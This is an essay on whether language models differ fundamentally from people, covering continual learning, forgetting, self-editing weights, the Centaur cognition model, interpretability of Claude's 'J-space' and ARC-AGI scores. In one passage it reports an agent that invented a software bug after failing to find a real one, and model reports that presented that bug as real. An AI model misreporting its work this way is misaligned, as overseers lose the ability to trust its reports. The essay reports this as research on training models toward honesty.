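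For some tasks, notes on past failures work much better than the saxophone analogy suggests. In a 2023 method called Reflexion, a model writes down what went wrong after a failed attempt and reads this before trying again, like Patel's teacher with her succession of pupils. Reflexion solved 91% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. Han and colleagues also describe Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft and saves each skill as a small program, which it can run again or build into a larger one. A saved program is closer to a skill than a written hint is, because the agent doesn't have to work out the steps again. But these successes are all in programming, where, unlike in a saxophone solo, the text is the whole performance.

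### Training on examples

Fine-tuning teaches a model by changing its weights. A developer might write several hundred requests for groceries, each with a correct order, and train the model on them. The change then affects every later conversation without taking up any context. But somebody has to write the examples and pay for the training, and each family needs its own version of the weights. Karpathy suggests using a technique called LoRA to keep a small set of extra weights for each person, which would be much cheaper.

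The model may then learn the examples too literally. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could not answer when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. The researchers found the same weakness with facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but named the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

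A model has little trouble with such questions when the same facts are in its context. Lampinen and colleagues compared the two ways of teaching in 2025, using the same information for both. Models generally drew more flexible conclusions from information in the context than from fine-tuning, for example when a question required reversing a fact or combining two facts. What models learn from fine-tuning lasts, but they tend to apply it more rigidly. A model fine-tuned on nut-free orders might never connect them with a cake for Anna's mother's house.

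A partial remedy is to train the model on what a text implies as well as on the text itself. Zweiger and colleagues at MIT fine-tuned a model on short passages and then asked it questions about them without showing it the passages. Training on the passages alone raised the share of correct answers only from 32.7% to 33.5%. The figure rose to 47.0% when the model had first learned to write out what each passage implied and trained on that as well. Lampinen and colleagues also got better results by adding such inferences to the training material. People benefit from something similar. Han and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which students who more often explained worked examples to themselves did better on later problems.

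### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can damage what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting that researchers first observed in small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network spreads its knowledge across all its weights, so a change that stores something new can overwrite something old. For example, fine-tuning on grocery orders adjusts the weights only to reduce errors on those orders. If the same weights also help with French verbs, the model's French can get worse without raising the error measured in training, because the examples contain no French.

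People forget too, but they don't usually lose one skill suddenly by learning another. Transformer's writer passed calculus twelve years ago and would fail it today, but didn't forget it that way. One explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have nothing like a hippocampus.

In a 2025 study, Jessy Lin and colleagues taught a language model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge questions it had previously been able to answer. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% with LoRA. They then tried a network with many memory slots and changed only the slots that the new facts used most. This model learned as much, but its score on the general knowledge questions fell by only 11%.

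IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts the remedies into three groups. One is to mix old material into the new lessons, and another is to add new weights for each new skill. The third is to limit how far important weights can move. DeepMind's elastic weight consolidation, from 2017, does this by adding a penalty to the error *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ on the new task:

*L* = *L*ₙₑᵥᵥ + (λ/2) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ*)²

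Here *w*ᵢ* is the value that weight *i* had before the lesson, and *F*ᵢ estimates how much the old abilities depend on it. Each weight behaves as if a spring held it to its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most to those abilities. The constant λ sets the overall stiffness. If λ is too low, the model forgets, and if it is too high, the model cannot learn.

### Training by reward

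The developer could instead let the model plan thousands of dinners and reward the plans that follow the rule. This also changes the weights, and it doesn't require anyone to write out correct orders. But it requires a reliable way to score each attempt, and usually many attempts.

Karpathy describes the training method as crude. A model might try a hundred solutions to a mathematics problem and get three right. Training then makes every step in those three more likely, including any wrong turns the model took before it found the answer. A person would review the work and decide which parts had gone well. Sutskever adds that in a long task, the model learns nothing until the final score. He thinks it needs a value function, which estimates how well the task is going while it is still under way. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that she has made a mistake, and a teenager learning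 to drive can feel how badly it is going without a teacher's marks.

The exception to the nut rule shows another difficulty. If Anna is away for six weeks of the year, a model that never orders nuts is right in 46 weeks out of 52, or 88% of the time. To do better, it would have to order nuts in different weeks and see what happened, which nobody would allow in a house with an allergic child. The developer would therefore have to simulate the family and program in the rule and its exception, which the father needed only one sentence to explain.

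Training by reward does build new skill where scoring is easy, as in mathematics. It also seems to do less harm to old abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained by reward forgot less than models trained on examples, even when both had learned the new task equally well. The poor results of BabyLM's interaction track don't show that reward is useless, since the models trained there were very weak. Developers teach current models new skills all the time, so the models are teachable in at least that sense. The teachability objection is about what a user can teach a model while working with it.

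### Changing the weights during use

By November 2026, several groups had published ways for a model to keep changing its weights after its main training. Google Research had been working towards this for about two years. In November 2025 it described Hope, a design in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. Gabe Goodhart of IBM said that Hope did not solve the problem of forgetting but suggested that spreading changes over different timescales could reduce it.

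Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, is close to what Karpathy had said was missing a year before. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model holds new information in fast, temporary parts of the network while it is awake. It then stops taking input and "sleeps" in two stages. In the first, it activates groups of unused weights, transfers the new information to them and clears the temporary parts. Because the new information gets fresh weights, it need not overwrite anything. In the second stage, which the researchers call dreaming, the model generates practice material that mixes different areas of knowledge, keeps the most useful of it and trains on that.

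The researchers tested this by teaching a model to translate several unfamiliar languages, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning or learning from context, the model lost the earlier languages as new ones arrived, but with sleep it lost almost nothing. Sleep also helped it learn facts from documents better than ordinary fine-tuning did. In the family's case, the father could explain the rule in the evening and the model would apply it in the morning without a note. Dreaming might also link the allergy with cakes and summer camps. But these are the developers' own results on a few kinds of test, and Google had not said it would use the method in a product.

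In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, its own graded answers to practice mathematics problems, and a workspace for writing programs. The model could edit its weights directly, without any of the usual training procedures, and test the result. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

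The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that only three of eight sessions produced an edit that the model submitted, and one of those three gains was too small to distinguish from chance. Each session began from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another, although the preprint's abstract gives the impression of steady progress. Three smaller models in the same family either made no edit or broke themselves, and by late November nobody had repeated the experiment.

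Earlier the same month, researchers at MIT had used GPT-6 Astra to edit a much smaller model. By changing 0.016% of its weights, they raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit probably removed an obstacle to using what the model already knew, since such a small change can hardly have taught it that much mathematics. If so, the original score would be another case where a model failed at something it had the capacity to do.

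These edits are not yet lessons in the father's sense. Nobody explained anything to the model that edited itself. It had 3,000 practice problems with grades to draw on, and it got somewhat better at the kind of task it could already do. But the experiments do refute the strongest version of the objection, that a finished language model cannot improve its own weights at all.

The weights of most products are also fixed partly by choice. Goodhart points out that companies trust a model because "if it worked yesterday, it should work today", and a model that kept learning could start to behave differently for each user. It might also learn something false or harmful from a user. So ChatGPT's failure to learn from its users is weak evidence that such a system could not learn from them.

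### Is the context window enough?

Some researchers reply to Patel that context and notes already amount to learning on the job. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that in-context learning may be enough. A new employee spends much of the first month reading documents and asking questions, and a model can read the same documents in minutes. Patel's own experience provides some evidence for this view. When he wrote an essay with a model, its first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote the paragraphs and showed it his versions. After about four paragraphs, its suggestions were good. If the session never had to end, the model could in principle keep improving.

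Patel has also offered Karpathy a more ambitious version of this reply. In-context learning appeared in pretraining without anyone designing it. If developers trained a model over many connected sessions and rewarded it for remembering, it might likewise learn to keep good notes or even retrain itself. Karpathy was not persuaded, because a model with an empty context window still starts again from the same place.

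Patel replies that neither context nor notes build new skill. A cook who has made a dish a hundred times works faster than someone reading the recipe, makes fewer mistakes and knows what to do when an ingredient is missing. A model with notes is like someone who reads the recipe every time. Its hundredth dinner plan can differ from its first only because of what the notes contain, and much of what an experienced cook or editor knows never gets into notes. Han and colleagues similarly say that better performance from prompting is not always durable learning.

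This is right about what lasts, but it understates what a model can do with material in its context. Translating Kalamang is a skill, and the models acquired a fair amount of it from a book, though they have it only while the text is in their context. That limit may not matter to a user who can always supply the text, but it matters a great deal for the many small lessons of a career, because holding them all in a context window would take a lot of computation and any summary would lose or distort some of them.

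An advertisement accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) promotes an agent called Grok Bot and describes how Patel's team uses it. The agent consults a file of notes on his preferences, suggests edits to interviews and proposes clips, which was one of the jobs he had complained about in 2025. He still reviews everything himself.

Others reply that continual learning is an engineering problem. Amodei said in August 2025 that it might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Karpathy thought that the remaining problems, including this one, were tractable but would take about a decade to solve. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn office work on the job as easily as a person does. Even Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, one part of the problem, "totally curable"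 in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, although he hopes to cure it in agents that learn from their own experience and not from human text.

Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic with a month of 2026 left. In September Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, still listed a failure to solve continual learning among the reasons why AI might not have transformed the world by 2036, though he thought this unlikely. But what engineers call an engineering problem can still be a large difference between people and models. If models need a new kind of memory before they can keep what they learn, more training of the usual sort would never have been enough, and there is a gulf between people and most current models that engineers are working to bridge.

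### What each side should expect

If context and notes are enough, a model that has worked for the family for six months should be about as useful as a human helper with the same experience, and should keep improving as its notes grow. If Patel is right, it will improve quickly at first and then level off, especially in matters of taste that are hard to write down. Deleting the notes should return the model to its initial level of performance.

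People who see the problem as one of engineering should expect methods like Google's to work in the largest models, over months of varied lessons and without much forgetting. If Sutskever is right, that will not be enough, because a model could remember every lesson and still apply it too narrowly, or need many more examples than a person would. Sutton's view implies that systems that start by imitating human text will eventually fall behind systems that learn from experience alone. The argument from teaching implies the most hopeful prediction, that a failure will disappear once the model gets the right lesson and will not come back if the lesson is in the weights.

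The family could test several of these predictions together. The father would explain the rule once, wait a month while the model learned many other things, and delete the conversation and all the notes. He would then ask for a cake for Anna to take to her mother's. If the model included walnuts, it might have forgotten the rule, or it might have remembered the rule but applied the exception without understanding the reason. The father could find out which by asking it to state the rule. Google's translation experiment addresses the first possibility, because it measured whether earlier lessons were retained after later ones. It provides much less evidence about the second, which Sutskever considers fundamental.

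## Do models reach their answers the way people do?

Two systems, such as a person and a giant look-up table, can give the same answers by different processes, and the difference may appear only in untried cases. If the model leaves walnuts out of Anna's cake, her father will probably conclude that it has understood the rule, but it may have left them out only because earlier orders for her mother's house never included nuts. It would then also leave walnuts out of her mother's orders while Anna is at summer camp.

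### A model that predicts people's choices

Psychologists usually build a separate mathematical model for each kind of experiment. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to cover many kinds with one model. They gathered 160 experiments in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. They turned each person's session into plain text, giving the instructions and then what the person saw and chose. Then they fine-tuned a Llama model with 70 billion weights to predict the choices, using a form of LoRA that added only 0.15% as many weights as the original model had. *Nature* published the work in July 2025.

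Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on nine-tenths of the participants and tested it on the rest. For each choice, Centaur gave some probability *p* to the option that the person actually took, and its score was the average of −ln *p*. In the 2024 preprint it scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, because ln 0.64 is about −0.44. Here are the preprint's main results, converted in the same way:

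| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A gambling game with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions, a subject left out of the fine-tuning | 19% | 15% | none |

Centaur was fine-tuned only on choices, but its uncertainty about a choice also helped to predict how long people took to make it. Activity inside Centaur predicted people's brain scans better than activity inside Llama did. Binz and colleagues regard these results as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

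Good predictions are weak evidence of a shared process, though. A waiter can predict a regular customer's order without having any idea what the customer likes about the dish. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur was doing something similar. In one of the original tasks, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding altered the text in three ways:

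- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the person saw, pressed and won.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J when a choice came up, whatever the rest of the text contained.
- They removed everything except the choices, so that Centaur got only a string of I's and J's.

Liu and Ding did this for the four tasks on which Centaur had matched people best. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or the false one, and on two when it had only the string of choices. Its predictions were best with the original text, so it made some use of what they had removed. They conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

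Deleting the instructions doesn't prove much, because a careful reader could work out the game from the record of trees and points. The test with the false instruction is also ambiguous evidence. A person who received that instruction would press J every time, so Centaur failed to simulate that person. But the recorded choices came from someone who never received it, so anyone predicting that person's next choice would have good reason to ignore it. Liu and Ding's best evidence is the test that kept only the string of choices, since it left no task to understand.

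Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, also found that Centaur beat the specialised models when it was not given the task. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it was not given people's earlier choices. Much of its advantage therefore comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as repeating or alternating. People do have such habits, and a full account of their behaviour should include them, but the habits don't explain how someone works out whether a leafy tree will grow in the north garden.

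Live Science reports that Ding compared Centaur to a student who memorises answers. That comparison isn't quite right, because memorised answers would not have helped with new participants and new experiments. In their paper, Liu and Ding make a better comparison, to systems trained on multiple-choice reading tests, which learn to pick "All above choices are correct" because that option is so often right. This rule also works on new tests, as long as the same sort of people write them.

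Centaur's defenders can point to simulations in which it played whole games by itself, with its own earlier choices as input. In a game with two options, it did about as well as people and explored the less familiar option in a similar way. This is harder to explain by saying that Centaur was continuing someone's habits, because it had no person's record to work from. But Binz and colleagues ran such simulations on only three kinds of task.

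Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, objects that Centaur has none of the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways after simple changes to an experiment. Memory is one such limit. A person who hears a long list of digits once forgets most of it, while a language model can look back at anything in its context window. It is also hard to know which experiments were new to Centaur, because Llama's pretraining data may have included published descriptions of them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) recommends carefully examining the training data of such models.

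Even without these problems, Centaur would be a poor explanation of how people choose, because nobody can work out a theory by reading its 70 billion weights. A method called GeCCo instead uses a language model to write short programs that predict people's choices. According to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), these programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models written by hand. Psychologists can read the steps in such a program and design an experiment to test whether people follow them, which accurate predictions alone don't show.

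### Do models find the same questions hard?

If models and people solved problems in the same way, they would tend to make mistakes on the same ones. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 sets of model results with those of students on more than 4,000 questions. The questions came from the American medical licensing exam, a Cambridge test of English reading, and the two parts of the SAT, an American college admission test.

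In one part of the study, the models saw each question with its answer and estimated how hard students would find it. Li and colleagues compared these estimates with the students' results using rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the questions in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest, at 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 had 0.34. Asking the models to answer like a weak student usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

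But predicting which questions students find hard is different from finding the same questions hard, and experienced teachers also misjudge their pupils. The comparison was with students' results, not teachers' predictions, so it is unclear how poor 0.34 is.

Li and colleagues also treated the models as a class of pupils sitting the exams. They used a standard formula from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the ability θ of the pupil and the difficulty β of the question:

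P(right) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(θ − β))

Fitting this to the models' right and wrong answers gives a measure of how hard each question is for models, which can be compared with how hard it is for students.

| Exam | Models' estimates and students' difficulty (average correlation) | Models' own difficulty and students' difficulty (correlation) | Hardest third for students: share that over 90% of models got right |
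|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing | 0.13 | 0.13 | 70% |
| Cambridge reading | 0.30 | 0.31 | 22% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.29 | 0.30 | 26% |
| SAT maths | 0.41 | 0.39 | 32% |

So models and students find somewhat similar questions hard, but the agreement is weak, partly because the exams were too easy for the models. For three-quarters of the medical questions, over 90% of the models got the right answer. When nearly all the models get a question right, their answers give little information about how hard it is. The information that remains comes mostly from weak models such as Llama 2, so the figures reveal little about where the strongest models go wrong. The exams also contained hardly any questions like the one about mugs. On each exam, at most 1.3% of questions were easy for students but too hard for most of the models.

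Li and colleagues' method also does not support their conclusion that the models cannot predict their own mistakes. They base this conclusion on the models' difficulty ratings, which were only slightly more likely than chance to be higher for a question the model got wrong than for one it got right. But the models had rated how hard the questions were for students, so a model that could predict exactly where it differed from students would also have done badly on this measure.

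Another way to compare errors is to keep the steps of a task the same and change only how common the answer is. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter was shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A year later they tested o1, an early reasoning model. It did better overall but was still more accurate on likely text, and it wrote out more intermediate steps when the text was unlikely.

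People also benefit from likely text, since someone who has decoded "happy birth" will guess the rest. But a careful person can ignore what sounds right and shift each letter in turn. GPT-4's results suggest that it partly guessed the likely message, as its training would lead one to expect. The results for o1 look more human, because people also take longer when the text is unexpected. But those results date from 2024, and a current model could write a program to do the decoding, which should make the wording irrelevant. Error patterns alone also cannot identify a process, because different processes can fail on the same problems.

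### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network between the question and the answer. Sometimes they train a simple program to read information off the network's internal activity. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention a network trained only on written lists of chess moves, whose activity contained a detailed map of the board and an estimate of the opponent's strength. But a network can contain information without using it, as in the counting test with strips of objects. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether the answer changes.

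In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a large study of this kind on the company's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, wanted to find the patterns of activity that a model can put into words. At each layer, the activity for one token is a long list of numbers, *h*. They calculated how a small change in *h* at layer *l* would change the activity at the last layer, for that token and later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand texts:

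*Jₗ* = average of ∂*h*(last layer) / ∂*h*(layer *l*)

Multiplying *h* by *Jₗ* and then applying the model's usual output step ranks the words that this activity inclines the model to produce, now or later. The averaging removes effects that occur in only one text. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of up to about 25 of these patterns the J-space. They make up less than a tenth of the variation in activity at any layer.

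For example, one prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps changed Sonnet 4.5's answer as expected 70% of the time. The model had therefore worked out the animal first and used it to find the number of legs, as a person might.

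The model can also use the same pattern to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Over a wider range of concepts and questions, though, a swap had the expected effect in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength.

Other tasks did not depend on the J-space. When the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. With the strongest J-space patterns suppressed, the model could still judge grammar, classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but it could hardly answer any questions like the one about spiders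 and was much worse at decoding ciphers. Its mathematics suffered less when it could write out the steps, presumably because the written steps partly replaced the J-space.

Global workspace theory, an influential account of the human brain, describes a similar division. It holds that most of the brain's work is automatic and takes place in specialised circuits. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where every circuit can use it and the person can report it and reason with it. The theory is meant to explain consciousness, but its account of reasoning can be tested separately. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, see many parallels with the J-space. Nobody designed Claude to have a workspace, and they suggest that brains and networks may both develop one because it is a good way to achieve flexible thinking.

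Some details are also similar. People told not to think of a white bear think of it more than people given no such instruction. Likewise, telling the model to ignore a concept while it copied a sentence made the concept appear in the J-space, though less than telling it to concentrate on the concept did. In another experiment, the researchers blended the inputs for two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, activity switched sharply to one country or the other. Something like this happens in the brain when a faint stimulus either becomes conscious or fades.

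Models also differ greatly from people. Loops between brain regions can keep a thought going for as long as it is needed, but a language model has only one pass per token and must write something down to take a thought further. Human working memory holds a few items and fades within seconds, whereas a model can retrieve any earlier part of its context. Dehaene and Naccache point out that nothing that passes through the J-space in a conversation changes the model's long-term connections.

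It is unclear how much of the J-space's resemblance to a human workspace comes from the method used to find it. Gurnee and colleagues searched for patterns linked to single words or parts of words, so they could not have found a workspace made of images. They also found that number words were among the hardest concepts to swap, but could not tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or represents them in a way the method misses. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own systems. Dehaene and Naccache wrote their commentary at Anthropic's invitation and proposed some of the experiments, so they know the work well but are not independent of it.

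### Human answers by an unhuman method

A model can explain its arithmetic as a person would but do it differently. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how an earlier Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of circuits estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done this, its answer described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, while its actual method developed through practice in predicting sums.

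Dehaene and Naccache compare this with people's mistaken accounts of their own thinking, such as the reasons people give for choices they did not make. The comparison shows that an inaccurate explanation doesn't prove that a mind is unlike a human one. But most people who say they carried the one when adding really did carry it, so people's explanations of slow, deliberate work are fairly good evidence of how they did it. A model's explanation may be much weaker evidence.

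At a coarser level, a model's process on the same kind of task can look human. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the ranking in turn, before the answer 49. A person would take the same steps in the same order. The model may still have carried out each step by a method that nobody learns at school, so whether its process is like ours depends on whether we compare the order of the steps or the method used for each one.

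### Does a different process mean a lesser ability?

How a system reaches its answers matters to its capacity when it determines which cases the system can handle. The model that added 36 and 59 using two circuits is no worse at addition if those circuits work equally well for other sums. A system that decodes a cipher partly by guessing likely words is less capable, because it will fail when the message is unusual. Exploiting people's habits is a good way for Centaur to predict their choices, but Binz and colleagues claim that the model can also simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. To do that, it must respond to the description. People change what they do when the instructions change, and Liu and Ding's results suggest that Centaur often will not.

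An unfamiliar process can also make a system harder to teach. When a child gets a sum wrong and explains how she did it, her teacher can find the mistaken step and correct it. If a model says it carried a digit when it did not, a teacher who corrects the carrying is correcting a step that never took place. But teaching a model what to say can also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted records of Claude Haiku 4.5 working on tasks, and trained the model only to answer thoughtfully if asked at that point which principles it should be considering. They then tested it without asking that question. In 27 test cases, the model had to report on work in which an agent had invented a software bug after failing to find a real one. Another language model graded the reports from 0, for admitting the invention, to 1, for presenting the bug as real. The training lowered the average score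 from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words like "honest" and "ethical" that the training had strengthened, the score rose back to 0.22.

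## Which failures disappeared and which remain

If a failure comes from a gulf between people and models, later models of the same general kind should keep failing in the same way. Researchers and journalists have called several failures fundamental since 2022, and enough time has passed to check whether some of them remain. The check is imperfect because developers have changed the models' training and tools as well as their size.

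One of the broadest claims about the limits of language models is harder to test than claims about particular tasks. In a 2022 essay quoted in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. The strongest models now also learn from pictures and from rewards for solving problems, so their successes can't refute this claim.

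### Multiplication and the zebra puzzle

A magazine puzzle from 1962 describes five houses in fifteen sentences, such as "The Englishman lives in the red house", and asks who owns the zebra. The solver has to combine the clues to find the answer. In 2023 Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI and her colleagues tested GPT-4 on puzzles of this type. It always solved versions with two houses and two facts about each. With four houses and four facts about each it solved 10%, and with the original five houses it solved none. It also multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, but four-digit numbers only 4% of the time. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* presented these results as signs of a hard limit.

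Dziri's team also tried to teach a model to multiply. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplications, including three-digit by three-digit and four-digit by two-digit problems. It did very well on new problems of the same sizes but got 2% right on four-digit by three-digit problems. A child who has learned long multiplication can use it on longer numbers because the steps are the same, but GPT-3 had evidently learned something narrower. The model had been given lessons, so a defender of the argument from teaching can excuse this failure only by saying they were the wrong lessons.

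An experiment on addition suggests that this excuse is sometimes correct. Tom Goldstein and his colleagues gave a transformer extra information about each digit's position in its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it added 100-digit numbers with 98% accuracy, compared with about 3% for a model without the extra information. This network could learn a method that worked on numbers much longer than its training examples, once it could tell which digits to add together.

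Quanta Magazine also describes proofs by Binghui Peng and others that a transformer of a given size cannot solve certain problems that require combining many facts. A larger model can solve larger versions of these problems, but some versions will always be too large for it. Haotian Ye and colleagues proved that writing out intermediate steps also lets a transformer solve harder problems, although Ye warned that a real model might not learn to benefit from this.

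Later models did learn to combine steps in new ways. Keller and Eisenmann mention a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and OpenAI's proof about Ramsey numbers followed in 2026. Neither repeats Dziri's test, but a system without this ability could hardly have produced them.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old ones helps little. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Language models did so badly at first that critics often cited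 the puzzles as evidence that the models could only recall what they had read.

The ARC Prize foundation now runs the tests and has released two harder versions. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets no instructions and has to explore a small game to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
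| ARC-AGI-2 | 24% (best competition entry, 2025) | 91% (best competition entry, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.5% (best model at the March 2026 release) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026) |

The score for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the December results come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The winning team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, also gives the result for ARC-AGI-2.

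A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions for each level among those who finished. Before the launch, it expected this measure to keep separating people from machines, because a machine might complete a game only after much more trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this did not happen. When Astra could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, it took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline.

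The count covers only what a player does inside the game, not Astra's enormous prior training or people's years of handling objects and playing games. So it doesn't settle LeCun's dispute with his critics over the learner driver. It does show that a model can now learn how a small, unfamiliar world works from few experiments, which earlier models could not do.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean that a typical person can. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two people had to solve each puzzle within two attempts, usually out of nine or ten who tried it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of the first version in which 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten or so people who tried them. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that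 the average human tester scored 48% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, and its estimate may not apply to the hidden games used for official results. But if the claim is that models lack something every human mind has, we should compare them with a typical person rather than the best of ten, and by that standard the best models have probably overtaken people on these tests.

### One model, two scores

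ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra in September, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and decides how much of the past it can still see. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other one, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses a long game so that it fits in the context window. Faisal reports similar gaps for newer models:

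| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined this in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much.

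Memory also mattered more than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter when its reasoning effort was set to none, well above its score at maximum effort with the standard harness. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the like-for-like change was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large improvement for two months.

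The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, who can remember what they were thinking a moment ago without writing it down. The standard harness erases a model's reasoning after every move, a handicap that none of the human testers had. ARC Prize uses the standard harness mainly to compare companies' models on equal terms, but also because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes.

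Both harnesses provide memory only for the game in progress. A person who has played ten of these games starts the eleventh with some idea of what their designers like to do, whereas a model starts it with the same weights it had before the first. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore compatible with the teachability objection, though it refutes the cruder claim that a language model cannot learn from experience even during a game.

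### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, while scores on such tests were rising, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the new reasoning models had reached a limit. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. Only one disc may move at a time, and no disc may rest on a smaller one.

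To move *n* discs, the player has to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the other *n* − 1 on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves, then

*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1.

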